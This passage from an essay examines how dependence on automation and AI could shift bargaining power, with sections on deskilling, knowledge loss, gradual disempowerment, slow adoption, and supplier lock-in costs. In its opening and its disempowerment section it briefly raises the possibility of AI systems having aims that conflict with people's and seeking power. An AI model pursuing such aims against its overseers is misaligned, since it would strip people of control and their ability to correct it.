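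Kaczynski's claim that machines would end up in effective control also has a gap under Emerson's definition. Power matters when one side demands something that the other would rather refuse, and a protective relay makes no demands. A city that depends on its relays is in the power of the people who own, program or could sabotage them. The machines themselves could hold that power only if they had aims that conflicted with people's. Some AI researchers think that future systems could have such aims, but that claim needs its own evidence. The outcome in which an elite controls the machines doesn't require the machines to have aims of their own.

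### Skill as bargaining power

Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution. A machinist who once decided how to cut a metal part now loads it into a machine that follows a program from the office. The machinist has less say over how the work is done, and the firm can hire a lower-paid worker instead. On this view, employers benefit from deskilling, so it isn't an accidental side effect. Critics replied that Braverman underestimated workers' resistance and overlooked jobs that had come to need more skill.

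The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have since found evidence for both sides. In *Expertise* (2025), they start with two jobs that computers changed greatly.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the US | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks in the US | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
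| Their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks, but pay rose by 39% for accounting clerks and fell by 13% for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by how much expertise the remaining tasks required. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the harder work of solving problems, so fewer people were qualified and those who were could earn more. Inventory clerks lost their most expert tasks, such as checking prices and records, and kept counting and stocking. Far more people could do that work, so employment grew and pay fell.

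To test this on 303 occupations without relying on anyone's opinion of a job, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in official task descriptions. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and mostly appears in one subject, as terms from plumbing or ornithology do. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had gained and lost. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have lower pay and more workers relative to the rest of the economy, and the reverse was true of those that lost simple tasks.

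Another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs is that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer. Either way, higher pay for the remaining clerks did not help people who could no longer get such a job. Braverman's account fits the inventory clerks well but does not hold for automation in general.

AI could have both effects too. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that it could make some elite jobs harder to enter while opening other skilled work to more people. If a nurse can safely use AI to make diagnoses that once required a doctor, the nurse gains and the doctor loses some bargaining power, but patients may well be better off. Society therefore doesn't always lose when a profession loses bargaining power, especially if the profession had been charging a lot for scarce knowledge.

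### Skills that no employer pays to teach

Those results concern people who already have jobs, but some economists have recently modeled how automation could affect the supply of future experts. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide proposed a model in which juniors learn by doing simple tasks alongside experienced colleagues. If firms automate those tasks, they save money now, but fewer people learn the parts of the job that nobody writes down. The harm appears years later, when the experienced staff retire.

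A firm may see the problem and still have no reason to fix it. Suppose that training a junior costs £60,000 more than using AI for the same simple tasks, and that the resulting expert will later be worth £100,000 to whoever employs them. If the expert has an even chance of leaving for a competitor, the firm expects to get back only £50,000, so it doesn't train anyone, even though society would have gained £40,000. A junior could solve this by accepting lower pay while learning, as apprentices long did, but many could not afford to.

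In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar describe a similar loss of shared knowledge. In their model, a person who works out a problem also adds a little to the community's knowledge. Accurate AI advice removes much of the reason to make that effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort, the shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice on particular problems. Somewhat less accurate AI could then be better for society in the long run.

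Both papers show that people could learn less for understandable reasons, but neither measures how much learning is being lost. In Acemoglu and his co-authors' model, only people's efforts add to shared knowledge, so the collapse would be less likely if AI systems also added to that knowledge. Even then, people might benefit from discoveries that few of them could check.

### Gradual disempowerment

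The fullest recent version of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people without suffering for it.

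Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing wages. A recession or a general strike reduces that revenue, so the government has reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If it instead gets most of its revenue from a few companies whose AI systems do the work, it has more reason to please those companies. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and voters who get their information from AI may not notice. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes would reinforce one another, so that people could not rely on the state to correct the economy or on public opinion to correct the state. People could lose their influence in this way even if no AI system sought power and each did what its owner wanted.

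*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists power concentration and mass unemployment separately from enfeeblement, its term for people's dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. This distinction is useful because the problems need different remedies. Practice can preserve a skill, but a skilled person still has little bargaining power if no employer or government needs them.

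The closest historical comparison is with countries whose governments live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a longer period and found in 2011 that it generally did not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. The comparison suggests that institutions built before the money arrives may survive it, a more hopeful view than that of Kulveit and colleagues.

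Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, but many democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody knows how long voting rights would last if most citizens cost the state more than they contributed. Still, the example shows that people can have power without being economically useful.

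Critics also argue that if AI systems reliably do what people want, people can ask them for help. An AI adviser could warn a voter that a law would weaken her influence, or help thousands of voters organise. This is a serious objection, but advice doesn't remove competition. A company's AI adviser might warn that replacing staff will contribute to a social problem, but that rivals will undercut the company if it keeps them. The company would need a law or agreement that also binds its rivals, so the outcome would depend on whether people still had enough political power to get one.

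In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if all realistic ways of restoring people's influence have disappeared. Delegation doesn't meet this standard while people can still overrule the systems, replace them and change the institutions that use them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how disempowerment might become permanent, but evidence that institutions need people less would not show that it has.

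Expert opinion partly supports the concern about power. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three anonymous rounds. On average, the experts thought that even with practical safeguards, the concentration of power had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, as did inequality and unemployment. Overreliance on AI was not among the five risks rated above 10%, though every risk was rated above 5%. These ratings are opinions, not measured frequencies, and "catastrophic" covered very different harms, from a loss of more than $100 billion to more than a million deaths.

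### Farms, new jobs and slow adoption

People have long depended on skills they lack, and much of this dependence is good. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Most other workers could not feed themselves if farms and supermarkets closed, yet they eat better than their great-grandparents and can spend their time on other things. Few people would give up vaccines or surgery to become less dependent on doctors. People can benefit from knowledge they don't have, as Hayek argued about prices.

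This fully answers anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself. But some kinds of dependence on food and medicine have done great harm. In the 1840s millions of poor people in Ireland lived mainly on one variety of potato. When a disease destroyed the crop, about a million people died, partly because the government did too little to help. Like Forster's characters, as Jonsson describes them, they had adapted to a narrow and unreliable way of living. Modern consumers depend on farms just as much, but they can choose among many crops, regions and sellers. In medicine, Joy points to antibiotics, which have become less reliable because their overuse has produced bacteria that resist them.

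Another reply is that new skills replace the old ones. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that jobs that did not exist in earlier decades create new kinds of expertise, which employers pay extra for. They argue that this has helped to offset the jobs lost to automation. New work also responds to demand in particular places. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, also titled *What makes new work different from more work?*, reports that building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into better-paid, more expert jobs. Governments can therefore encourage new skills instead of waiting for them to appear.

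This is good evidence about past pay and employment, but it would be a poor guide to the future if AI could learn the new work as quickly as people do, because the extra pay comes from the skill's scarcity. A society could also have more skill than ever and still lack the particular skills it would need in an emergency, because new expertise doesn't replace what was lost. For example, a former grid engineer may have a well-paid job designing AI software, but that work doesn't help restart the grid.

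In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how fast organisations adopt it. They expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity, similarly, did little for factory productivity for almost 40 years, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a large part of people's work, through direct approval but also through audits, monitoring and limits on what systems may do.

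The Bank of England's survey fits this prediction in one respect, because almost none of the firms that completed it let AI agents act with broad autonomy. But most of them already use agents, so adoption has not been slow.

Slow adoption does not refute the arguments about gradual drift, though, because Butler, Kaczynski, and Kulveit and colleagues all described changes that nobody would notice from one year to the next. It does allow time to keep alternatives open, if somebody pays for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also weakest where competition drives adoption, because a firm that waits can lose its customers.

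### When dependence becomes harmful

A user may stay with a machine because it is better than the alternative, or because leaving has become too expensive. Suppose a city paid its staff £30 million a year to run a service by hand, and now pays a supplier £20 million a year to automate it. Let h be the annual cost of running the service by hand, R the one-off cost of going back and T the number of years over which the city spreads that cost. Ignoring interest, the most the supplier can charge each year before the city would do better to go back is

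h + R/T.

Soon after the change, the staff still live nearby and going back would cost £5 million. Spread over five years, that makes the limit 30 + 5/5, or £31 million a year. Ten years later, the city would have to recruit and train a whole new staff, at a cost of £50 million, and the limit would be £40 million a year. At that price, the city would pay £10 million a year more than it did before automating the service, and staying would still be its cheapest option.

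A rival supplier limits the first supplier's power even if no one remembers how to do the work by hand. If the rival charges £20 million a year and switching costs £5 million, the first supplier can't charge more than £21 million. In Emerson's terms, the city has another way to get what it wants, so the supplier has less power over it. However, the rival doesn't protect the city against a fault that both suppliers share.

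Someone also has to be able to judge the result. If the city can't tell good work from bad, a supplier can keep its price at £20 million and let the quality fall instead. The city then has no reason to call a rival, even though one is available, much as Wiener's factory owner had no reason to use a working switch.

Dependence is most harmful when people can't take the work back without severe hardship, have no other supplier and can't judge the results, because they then have no ordinary way to correct a service that is getting worse. Any one of these conditions alone is often tolerable. Most families can't go back to growing their own food, but they can try another shop and can tell when the milk is sour. A water company has no rival, but independent laboratories can test its water and a government can replace its managers.

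By this standard, the same finance firms have some cause for concern, since they rely on a few large suppliers and most lack a deep understanding of the AI they buy. But people still make most of the important decisions, so most firms could probably stop using the AI.

Emerson listed four ways to correct an unequal relationship, and each suggests a safeguard for a customer who depends on one supplier. The customer can need the service less, for example by keeping the most urgent work simple enough to do by hand. It can find another source, which is easier if contracts let it take its data in a form a rival can use. It can make itself more valuable to the supplier, perhaps by offering a longer contract. Or it can join with other customers, so that the supplier would lose too much business if they all left. Each safeguard has drawbacks. A longer contract, for example, makes it harder to leave.

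None of these safeguards measures whether dependence is growing. An organisation could check by having its staff run one part of the service without the machine every year and recording the time, cost and number of mistakes. If the costs stayed level, the claim that withdrawal becomes more expensive would be wrong for that service. If they rose year after year, the organisation would learn that its dependence was growing while it could still afford to return to human staff.
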